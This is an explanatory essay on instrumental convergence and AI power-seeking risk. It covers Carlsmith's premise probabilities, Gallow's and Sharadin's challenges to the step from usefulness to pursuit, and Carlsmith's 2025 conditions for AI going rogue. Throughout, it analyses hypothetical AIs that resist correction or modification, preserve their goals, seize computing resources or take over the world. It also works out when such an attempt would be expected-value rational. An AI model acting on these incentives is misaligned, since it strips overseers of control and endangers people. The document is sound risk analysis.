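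The usefulness claim establishes only that the system has an incentive, other things equal. The pursuit claim adds that the system will act on that incentive by default, which Carlsmith says is an empirical matter. He describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. Such a system could plan cleverly for town A without ever considering plans to hack into other computers or resist correction. Training might produce this restraint, since developers will penalise any power grabs they see. But the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognise as helpful, and he suspects that this would be a "delicate dance".

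Critics had objected that most people are not especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply makes the thesis more plausible by weakening it to a claim about what agents would do in *some* circumstances. His formal statement is weak in the same way, because it counts a system as fully safe in this respect only if the system would not seek power in response to any physically possible input. A system that would seize power only if a general handed it the launch codes fails this test, even if that never happens and the system does no harm.

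The alignment premise is instead about the situations that systems will actually meet after release. Carlsmith thinks full safety would be very difficult to achieve, but he is much less sure about safety in practice, so he gives the premise a probability of only 40%. Developers could give systems short-term objectives or narrow abilities. They could also make it benefit a system to cooperate, as a company does when it pays a contractor for his work and denies him access to its bank account.

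Selecting for good performance can produce goals nobody chose. Carlsmith cites a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents evolved to hide from predators in trees. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. This is evidence that training can produce a faulty objective, but the agents were not seeking power. An argument that faulty objectives lead to power-seeking still needs the pursuit claim.

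Carlsmith estimates the power-seeking premise on the assumption that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones. His remaining doubts are mostly about how people will behave. Developers have strong reasons to avoid a failure that does a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. They would probably see smaller accidents first and might respond to them. He still gives the premise a 65% probability, because many organisations will be able to build dangerous systems and some will be careless.

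The disempowerment premise depends partly on whether people could contain the damage and, as Thorstad argues, on the catastrophic pursuit claim. But Carlsmith counts the effects of all such systems together. If a thousand systems each took control of a thousandth of the world's resources, people would have none left, even though no system had tried to take everything.

The catastrophe premise is a judgement about value. It would be false if intelligent systems tended to adopt good final goals and so chose a good future. Carlsmith doubts that *final* goals converge in this way, and the instrumental convergence thesis does not imply that they do.

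### Changing the probabilities

If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, raising the probability of the power-seeking premise from 65% to 95% increases the total from about 5% to about 7.5%. Lowering that premise's probability to 10% reduces the total to about 0.8%.

But someone who changes her mind about the pursuit claim must also reconsider the alignment premise, because, as Thorstad observes, leading arguments for that premise also appeal to convergence. According to these arguments, safe systems are hard to build because it is hard to find goals that are useful to people but that power would not help achieve. If systems with faulty goals rarely sought power, developers could make many mistakes about goals without producing a power-seeking system.

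| Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 95% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 95% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

A sceptic about the pursuit claim should probably lower the alignment premise most. Carlsmith's 65% for the power-seeking premise already assumes that systems that would seek power are much easier to build than ones that would not. The sceptic thinks this is unlikely, but she can agree that if it were true, somebody would probably release a system that would seek power. Lowering both premises to 10% therefore risks counting the same doubt twice, so her estimate would be closer to 1.3% than to 0.2%.

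Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. Greater confidence in the power-seeking premise alone could not explain the rise, because raising that premise to 100% would increase the original total to only about 7.9%.

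Some readers thought the method made the estimate too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum thread about the report, pointed out that a 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that listing the steps to a catastrophe may bias estimates downwards, and that people should also ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that a long list of premises can have this effect. He tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. This again came to about 5%, though he had chosen the figures to be consistent with the longer version. He also warns that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong. He concedes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his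 premises were false, so his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

### Goals that reach beyond training

Carlsmith leaves open what kind of objective a system will have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, fills in this part of the argument for systems trained roughly as GPT-4 was, first on a large body of data and then with rewards based on human feedback. The paper assigns no probabilities.

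Ngo and his co-authors expect such systems to learn broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that apply over long periods, on large scales or in situations unlike any in training. They state the convergence thesis as a claim about usefulness, then infer from Russell's coffee example that even a system with a simple goal would pursue survival. But like LeCun, they note that this reason to survive ends once the coffee is delivered. A system that wanted to influence events for decades would have reason to stay in operation for decades, and would have that long to benefit from the effort of acquiring resources. Broad scope is therefore a bridging premise that makes power more useful to a system, though it doesn't guarantee that the system will seek it.

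Ngo and his co-authors support broad scope with evidence that trained systems often generalise. InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. They suggest that a more advanced system might likewise learn to follow instructions that take much longer or call for more ambitious behaviour. Training may also favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They compare this with people's desire for approval, which begins with those around them and later extends to strangers all over the world.

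The French example shows that a model can apply what it learned to a new language. It is much weaker evidence that a model will have goals about the distant future, since InstructGPT could follow a French instruction without having any goal beyond answering it. Ngo and his co-authors also expect developers to train systems directly on long tasks, such as running large organisations, which is a better argument for long-term goals.

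Broad scope also isn't dangerous by itself, because a system might have the broadly scoped goal of doing what people ask. Ngo and his co-authors therefore need to show that the goals will be harmful, and they expect training to reward some harmful goals consistently. For example, if supervisors give high marks to answers that are convincing but false, a system may learn to convince people rather than tell the truth. Ngo and his co-authors then argue that misaligned systems would gain power at humanity's expense, partly because some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and partly because people would use their own power to stop such systems.

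### How strongly a system must pursue its goals

Katja Grace argued in 2021 that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asked how strong such pressures are and how strong they would have to be to cause a disaster. She imagined a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, including buying research and building a vast mining empire.

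That last system is close to maximising a utility function, and Grace accepts that a maximiser would, for many possible goals, have reason to control almost everything. But strict maximisation requires more computation than any physical system could carry out, so every real agent falls short of it, some by a long way. She describes a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It tidies reliably but doesn't look for new ways to do so. More computing power might help it tidy, but it wouldn't try to get any unless one of its rules required it.

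Economic pressure need not push systems towards the far end of this range. Buyers want a machine that spares them from making every decision, but if strict maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, buyers have reason to want something less single-minded. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Grace expects market pressure to produce more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount.

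Her objection fits a weakness that Carlsmith had identified in his own argument. He assumes only that AI systems plan well enough for an observer to predict their behaviour from what would serve their objectives, not that they maximise expected utility. He worried that people might use a loose idea of planning at one step and a demanding one at another. Grace's example is a system that tries to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and devises business strategies but never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because it was not designed to. If such systems count as planners, Carlsmith's incentives premise is very likely true, but the pursuit claim is doubtful for many of the systems people will build. The pursuit claim is more plausible if only relentless planners count, but people have less reason to build those.

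Grace also doubts that AI systems will care much about the distant future. A person who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money for better chess lessons. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so she thinks developers may have little economic reason to train systems with very long-term goals. Her view conflicts with the expectation that goals will broaden after training. She allows that long-term goals might arise unintentionally, and neither side had measured how often this happens. A system with ten-year goals could also cause serious harm, particularly if it works much faster than people do.

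In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply point by point. They contend that existing work already answers some of Grace's objections and that the others disappear if the risk argument is stated slightly differently. Her question about strength does call for a different argument from the one she criticises. Defenders need to show that AI systems will be goal-directed enough to seek power without being told to, but not that they will be perfect maximisers.

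### Routes to catastrophe without convergence

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because he thinks people could contain most other failures. A malfunctioning grid controller can do a lot of damage, but it won't try to stop engineers from replacing it. This is a good reason to worry especially about systems that resist correction, but it doesn't show that a system would resist only because power helps it with some other goal, or that every catastrophe would involve a machine people were trying to correct.

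An AI system might want power for its own sake. The deep learning paper notes that many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reward a system for acquiring them until doing so became a final goal. Suppose developers train a system to run simulated companies, and the companies with the most cash usually do best. The system might learn to want cash and keep collecting it even when there was nothing useful to spend it on. Training rewarded this behaviour because cash was useful, but the trained system no longer needs an instrumental reason to continue. This kind of power-seeking could therefore occur even if agents don't infer "I should get power" from "power would help me". How far the system would go still depends on how much it wants cash compared with everything else.

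Carlsmith mentions this possibility and sets it aside. His power-seeking premise is still broad enough to include it, because it requires only that systems seek power as a result of problems with their objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a narrower version, in which systems seek power "in order to achieve their goals", wording that best fits instrumental power-seeking.

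People might also use obedient AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a possibility Carlsmith leaves out of his estimate. AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the risks of AI, gives one version that doesn't require malicious people. People who broadly agree about what is good in the present world might make very different choices if they had much more power. If AI gave some of them that power, they could bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. AI Impacts also lists two replies, that human values may be fairly similar and that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power. Neither reply depends on what goals AI systems have. If the pursuit claim is false, this danger might even be greater, because a would-be dictator would have less reason to fear that his AI systems would turn on him.

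Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe another possibility, in which humans lose influence gradually. If companies replaced workers with AI systems one job at a time, and governments came to depend more on taxes from those companies than on taxes from wages, most people would have less bargaining power, even if every system did only what its owner asked. Grace points out that AI systems may gain little power from their work if the proceeds go to their owners. That is a reason to doubt that the systems themselves would take over, but people who don't own any could still lose bargaining power.

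This process needs some incentive, such as competition between companies, and owners may want money and influence for instrumental reasons, but all the goals involved can be human. It could also happen alongside power-seeking by AI, since systems that sought power would gain it more easily in a society that already depended on them.

Carlsmith's argument and that of Ngo and his co-authors therefore lose most of their force if the pursuit claim is false, even if power would be useful to almost any agent. The arguments from misuse and gradual loss of influence do not depend on either claim about AI goals. The argument from rewarded power-seeking depends instead on what training teaches. If, to use invented figures, instrumental power-seeking by AI, human misuse and gradual loss of influence each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about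 14%. Completely refuting the pursuit claim would lower it to about 10%.

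## The step from useful to pursued is challenged, 2023–2024

Bostrom inferred the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim, and Carlsmith's argument relies on a similar step. Gallow challenged the inference in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted in June 2023, and in the paper he published the following year. He then examined the pursuit claim on its own by working out what we should expect a rational agent to do if we know nothing about its desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal.

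### Having a billion dollars and trying to get it

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He splits Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis into two claims at the word "implying". The first is that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for Sia to have. The second is that Sia will probably pursue them, which Gallow restates as a claim about what it would be rational for Sia to pursue. He finds the first claim plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list but denies that the second follows from it.

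For example, he says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Sia would also have to weigh the benefit against the time and the risk of failure.

Gallow also points out that the usefulness claim can be true for uninteresting reasons. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. This definition also ties power to an agent's particular ends, so Sia might gain power without people losing any. If "power" means having more options, it can be a burden, because choosing among many options takes effort and other people may resent someone who has far more options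 than they do.

Gallow accuses informal defenders of the thesis of a motte-and-bailey, the retreat from a bold claim to a modest one that is easier to defend. He traces this to an ambiguity in the phrase "will be incentivised". The claim that Sia will be incentivised to acquire computing power can mean that having more would be valuable to Sia, or that it would be rational for Sia to pursue more. The first is easier to establish, but only the second has implications for how Sia will behave.

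The criticism applies to Russell's 2019 reply to Zador, but not to Yudkowsky's definition in the Arbital entry or the theorems of Turner and colleagues, both of which already take the alternatives into account.

Some people told Gallow in conversation that the billionaire example would not carry over to a superintelligence, because it could acquire resources and technology at far lower cost than a person can. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming that Sia's costs are low means assuming something about its desires. The orthogonality thesis gives us reason to distrust such assumptions.

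This answer is only partly convincing. Sia's desires determine how much it minds losing an hour, but the number of hours a project takes depends largely on its abilities. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi and can make a fortune in twenty minutes instead of twenty years, it gives up far fewer digits to do so. But speed makes no difference to an agent that objects to the act itself. The candidate who refuses to stuff ballot boxes would still refuse if she could do it in a second. Gallow's case does not depend on this exchange, since he goes on to ask directly whether Sia would probably pursue the things on Bostrom's list.

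### Desires as numbers

Gallow represents Sia's desires with a function D that assigns a number to every possible world. A world is a complete way things could be, across all of space and history, and a higher number means that the world better satisfies Sia's desires. Sia can have desires about worlds in which it dies young or never exists.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, where D(W) is the utility of a world W and P_A(W) is the probability Sia gives to W, supposing that Sia does act A.

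To represent complete ignorance of what Sia wants, Gallow treats the numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them:

- Every world's number has the same average, μ.
- A world is as likely to score a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

If Sia has n acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as convergent when Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. This is a low bar. With a hundred acts available, an act with a 2% chance qualifies, even though Sia has a 98% chance of doing something else.

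Gallow lets the worlds include Sia's own acts, so his model allows for process-based preferences. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate pi and could take a break to turn people into something more useful. A model that recorded only the final outcome could leave out the possibility that Sia would rather not interrupt its calculations. He thinks a forecast about the real world shouldn't exclude that in advance. In such decisions, every act is the best one for infinitely many possible desires. He grants that this doesn't threaten the thesis, which is about what is likely.

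### One decision at a time

His central result for a single decision is that Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the two acts are. The expected utility of each act is a weighted average of random numbers that have the same mean and are equally likely to fall on either side of it, so neither act has an advantage. If Sia could only stay on or shut down, and no further choices followed, an observer should give each option a 50% chance.

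With three or more acts, an even contest between each pair does not mean that every act is equally likely to be the best of all. Gallow adds the assumption that the numbers follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and shows that Sia then favours acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by the magnitude of the act's probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(P_A(W₁)² + P_A(W₂)² + …)

An act certain to lead to one world has a magnitude of 1. An act equally likely to lead to either of two worlds has a magnitude of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, and one equally likely to lead to any of six worlds has a magnitude of about 0.41. The more worlds an act might lead to, the more its good and bad possibilities cancel out, so its expected utility tends to stay near the average. Such an act is rarely the best or worst option.

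The effect is modest and cannot grow very large. If Sia must choose among one certain outcome and two separate coin tosses, it picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. No act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being Sia's choice, because the best act must beat every rival, and an act has only an even chance of beating any given one. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

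None of this favours the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia cannot know what a cleverer version of itself would choose. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, its survival may also make the future harder to predict than its death would.

### When choices lead to further choices

Many arguments for instrumental convergence are about getting into a good position for later, so Gallow considers decisions with several stages. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best by then. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose at each later stage and takes the best next step given those choices. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied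 to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to choose acts that leave them more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, and Sia's desires for them come from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten. Sia therefore has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-state shutdown example. The two kinds of agent behave alike in this game, though Gallow warns that the size of the effect may differ between them in others.

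Gallow finds a similar bias towards desire preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best is one of the two in which Sia keeps its desires. Changing desires hands the later choice to an agent that may want something else, and Gallow expects this to count against changing them in a great many decisions. He calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* later disputed that rational agents have this reason to keep their goals.

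The bias has exceptions. In one example, Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one switches the goal back. Sia should press the left-hand button now, even though doing so changes its goal. Gallow notes that Sia has no instrumental reason to preserve its goal in this case.

### Why survival and resources do not make the list

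Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards having more choices can conflict with staying alive. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most nine rounds. Sia then has ten plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine, and nine of them include the first round. If each plan were equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it would have a 90% chance of playing the first round, although playing all nine would kill it about four times in five. Gallow expects a sophisticated Sia to be more cautious than a resolute one, but the bias towards choices still works against survival.

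In this game, only the dangerous option leads to further choices. More often, dying removes an agent's later choices, so Gallow's bias would favour survival. It would favour resources and technology only in some cases, when they open up further choices. He accepts that the bias may overlap with Bostrom's list in particular decisions, and denies only that it amounts to a general bias towards survival, resources or power.

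Gallow nevertheless calls the thesis "mostly false", because for most items on the list there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This objection is weaker than "mostly false" suggests, since Bostrom claimed convergence for a wide range of situations, not all of them, and a few contrary decisions do not refute that. The objection's force depends on how common such decisions are, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face.

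His case against the forecast of catastrophe is better supported. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it. It also isn't clear that the biases favour extermination. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them would depend on how they responded. Other agents tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. And people who threaten Sia's desires in some ways might help to satisfy them in others.

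### Objections to the random draw

In comments on Gallow's draft, one reader complained that none of the decisions in it included anything like improving technology or gathering resources. The reader described a world with a million time steps where an agent could do both, and expected most agents with random goals to do so early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases here. An early step that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, which makes the step more likely, but those plans may leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

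The reader then compared two plans of a million steps. One makes a million small changes to the world, and the other first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Gallow's theorem implies that Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. The reader accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because the thesis concerns how many of the best plans *begin* by improving technology, and almost all of them might. Similarly, in Gallow's prize example, Sia is equally likely to prefer the first prize or the fifth, yet it nearly always waits on the first day. To remove both biases Gallow had mentioned, the reader proposed making every outcome certain and giving Sia the same number of actions with or without the technology, and still expected Sia to favor improving its technology.

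The answer depends on Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. For example, Sia might have a dial set at 0 that can be turned to −1 or 1 without the technology, and to −10 or 10 with it. If the values of these four positions are drawn independently from the same distribution, the technology leads to Sia's favourite half the time. But −1 and 1 might be so close together that Sia values them equally, while −10 and 10 still have independent values. Then there are only three distinct values, two of which require the technology, so the technology leads to Sia's favourite two-thirds of the time.

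Several readers rejected the independence assumption because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow said he had picked the most natural distribution he could find, to be fair to the thesis, and invited critics to name a better one. The dial example suggests an alternative, but only if we assume that Sia cares about position. An agent that cared about whether the number was odd would count different settings as similar. Tarsney, who also uses randomly generated goals, later found partial support for the claim that agents would seek power.

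Another reader thought that talk of "most goals" was arbitrary, and that the only distribution worth discussing was the one that actual training produces. Gallow similarly concludes that researchers should study what desires future AI systems are likely to have, and whether they will have any.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin begins with an ordinary idea about reasons. A person who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, because doing so promotes that goal. If the umbrella is full of holes, or the person would like to get wet, the reason disappears. Philosophers have long looked for reasons that survive such differences in goals, usually with hopeful results. John Rawls, for example, based his principles of justice partly on goods that people would want whatever their plan of life. Bostrom's argument has the same structure but a frightening conclusion, and Sharadin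 sets it out as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. Almost any superintelligent agent therefore has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and concentrates on the second, which seems obvious because an agent can always trade spare energy for something it needs. But if the conclusion is true, people may have to stop building such systems, and he thinks such a large decision needs a proper account of promotion to support it.

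On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The difficulty is to say more likely than what. Sharadin considers three answers, using an academic called Artie:

- **Than if the agent did nothing.** Artie will get a job only if he leaves the hiring committee alone. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
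- **Than if the agent did not perform the action.** An email to either the chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and if he didn't write to the chair he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances, though it guarantees success.
- **Than it was just before.** Artie will probably publish regularly, which gives him a 95% chance of tenure, so his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing now and then would give him 75%. This counts as working against his goal, though it is far better than publishing nothing.

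Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between two actions. Publishing now and then promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

The same change makes Bostrom's second premise incomplete, because it doesn't specify an alternative. Sharadin shows why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people rather than poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but this should worry his neighbours only if those are his only two meals. Sharadin applies the point to resources:

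| Seeking extreme resources rather than … | Promotes almost any goal? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking none | Very plausibly | Only where the agent has no moderate option |
| Seeking moderate resources | No | Yes, if only moderate levels are safe for people |

He suggests that an agent with a moderate income would rarely have to choose between everything and nothing. For many goals, a moderate amount is enough. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now will do as well with one dollar as with a million.

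Bostrom could reply to the gum example that, on the probabilistic account, any increase in the chance of success counts, however small. His paperclip maker, for instance, could keep using resources to recheck its count. This reply might bring many modest goals back within the second premise. But trying to acquire those resources takes time and may provoke opposition, which lowers the chance of success, and a reason based on a tiny improvement is easily outweighed. Sharadin expects any such reasons to be very weak.

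### Fit and open-ended goals

The other account Sharadin considers is based on fit. A goal describes how the world should be, and an action promotes it by making the world match that description more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal with each grain it counts. This account can handle goals that nobody could fully achieve, where the probability of success is always zero. It doesn't support Bostrom, though, because acquiring enormous resources doesn't itself add any grains to the count. Extreme resources improve the fit only if the goal is partly about resources.

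This problem is less serious for Bostrom than it seems, because the fit-based account has trouble explaining ordinary means in general. A train ticket to Paris is useful because it makes getting there more likely, not because it makes the traveller's surroundings more like Paris. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with probability for this sort of reason, and argues that the need for a comparison then returns.

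Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that Bostrom needs to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, and has not. Sharadin also argues that even for these goals, having extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones while *pursuing* them is worse, because the attempt is harder and failure could be more devastating. Like Gallow, Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

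For an open-ended goal, however, the size of the possible gain matters as well as its probability. Suppose an AI can rent a data centre and calculate a trillion digits for certain, or try to seize every computer in the world, which would yield a thousand trillion digits if it worked and none if it failed. If the AI values each digit equally, it should attempt the seizure when the chance of success is above one in a thousand and rent the data centre when it is below that. Sharadin is right that the usefulness of the computers doesn't determine which it will do, but an agent with this goal would accept odds that would deter almost any person who merely wanted to be rich.

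## The premises that connect usefulness to pursuit, 2025

Gallow and Sharadin argued that power can be useful to an AI that has no good reason to pursue it. If they are right, defenders of the pursuit claim need to explain when usefulness does lead to pursuit. Carlsmith (2025) addressed this question in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He wrote that people too often leave the idea of instrumental convergence vague, as he had in some of his own earlier work. He argued that whether an AI acts on an incentive to seek power depends on all of its options and motives.

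Carlsmith lists agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites for an AI to go rogue, by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Together, these prerequisites cover most of the bridging premises that earlier critics had raised one at a time. He counts resources, freedom, survival, social influence and protection from modification as forms of power. An AI that buys computing time with a budget its owners gave it is therefore gaining power, but it isn't going rogue.

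### Planning and caring about consequences

The first four conditions in the table concern agency and the last two concern motivation.

| Condition | What it requires | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry one out | A thermostat |
| Behaviour driven by plans | The AI's planning produces the behaviour in question | A language model that writes a decent business plan on request, but doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects |
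| Coherent execution | The AI keeps to a plan long enough to complete it | An agent that starts copying itself to another server, then drops the plan when a new task arrives |
| Consideration of rogue plans | The AI's search includes a plan for seeking power | Grace's Walmart system, which devises business strategies but never thinks of manipulating everybody's brains |
| Concern for consequences | The AI cares at least a little about what happens in the world | A system that only wants its present step to follow an approved procedure |
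| A long enough time horizon | The AI cares about a period in which it could both gain power and use it | A coding system with ten minutes to finish its task, too little time to break into other computers |

An AI that fails to consider a rogue plan might reject the plan if it did consider it, or might carry it out. Someone who has never thought of embezzling from her employer might reject the idea at once if it occurred to her. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. Carlsmith finds the second case more worrying as a model for AI safety, because people would be relying on a superintelligent system to keep making the mistake of overlooking such a plan.

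Shah said that the argument from coherence to power-seeking was missing the premise that the AI cares about consequences. This premise is easy to satisfy, even for an AI whose only desire is not about outcomes, such as the desire to act as some imaginary judge would approve. If the judge would approve of curing a disease, the AI has an outcome to work towards, and power might help.

The time horizon is harder to assess, because the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain power and use it. Like Grace, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the entire future, but managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow could require a horizon of years. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if training it to be harmless gave it the goal of minimising harm in the distant future.

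As in his 2021 report, Carlsmith expects people to build agents of roughly this kind because they would be useful. He thinks the agents of early 2025 already planned, acted on their plans and cared about outcomes, at least weakly. He is much less sure about the remaining condition, that seeking power would be rational for the AI overall.

### When an attempt is worth making

To analyse the AI's incentives, Carlsmith compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. The result depends on five things:

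- how much the AI values the power it would gain
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it would find failure
- how good its best cooperative alternative is
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. She will have to lie and steal whether or not she succeeds, and if she does, she will also have to move abroad under a new identity.

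Suppose, with invented figures, that she values her present life at 60, a rich life on the run at 100 and being caught at 0. If her chance of success is 50%, the attempt is worth 50 on average, so she should keep her job even if she has no scruples. If her chance rises to 80%, the attempt is worth 80, and she should make it unless her dislike of lying and stealing outweighs the gain of 20.

The value of success to a conqueror also depends on how she achieves it. A country is worth less to her if she has to destroy its cities and kill its people to take it. Similarly, an AI that needed allies with different goals would have to share whatever they won together.

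A simple model, which is not Carlsmith's, isolates the effect of the chance of success. Give every agent a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and assume that none of them dislikes the means. Let u be the value of an agent's present situation, and let u be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the agents. Almost every agent would gain from having power, because 1 is more than u. But an agent with a chance p of success can expect only

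p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

from an attempt, so it should try only if p is greater than u. The share of agents that try is therefore equal to p.

| Chance of success | Share that would gain from having power | Share that would try to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost all | 5% |
| 50% | Almost all | 50% |
| 90% | Almost all | 90% |

Power is equally useful to all the agents in the table, so the usefulness claim is true in every row. The pursuit claim is false in the first row and true in the last.

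The other factors also change the result. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, 80% of the agents try at a 90% chance of success, and none try at an even chance. If failure is again worth 0 but all the agents dislike the means by 0.2, 70% try at a 90% chance of success.

The spread of u may matter most, and it need not be even among real systems. If the agents are all content, with u between 0.9 and 1, none tries until the chance of success passes 90%. But an AI that values every paperclip equally and runs one small factory might value its present situation at a thousandth of what it could have if it controlled the world's factories, so it would accept very poor odds. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, half of the agents try at a 5% chance of success.

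Even a small share of agents trying to escape their operators' control could be dangerous if there were many agents. If a thousand agents each had a 5% chance of succeeding if they tried, 50 of them would try in the original model. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92%. Copies of a single AI would be less independent, since they would tend to make the same choice and mistakes.

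Carlsmith uses his framework to argue that people can reduce the danger without making an AI perfectly trustworthy or completely powerless. Societies prevent theft partly by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Developers could likewise make an AI's attempts to gain power less likely to succeed, make cooperation more attractive to it, and strengthen its aversion to the methods it would have to use. He thinks alignment work has focused too much on the extremes, such as systems that people could trust with any amount of power.

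### The assumption that takeover is easy

Most of these factors received little attention in early arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith's explanation is that those arguments were about a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. That condition is somewhat stronger than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which requires only that the system can take over.

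Ease and variety address different problems with the argument. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, it can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that involves nothing it objects to. An AI with a firm rule against lying, for example, might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't consider lying. It then needs only a slight preference for having taken over the world to make the attempt worthwhile.

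In the simple model, the share of agents that try approaches 100% as p approaches 1. Bostrom's inference from usefulness to pursuit is therefore much more reasonable for an AI with near-absolute power, provided it can also avoid means it dislikes. Gallow's objection is stronger when success is less certain. Suppose an AI wants one paperclip to exist and is 99.9% sure that it has made one. If it could take over the world without risk, it might do so to check. But if a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclip, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%.

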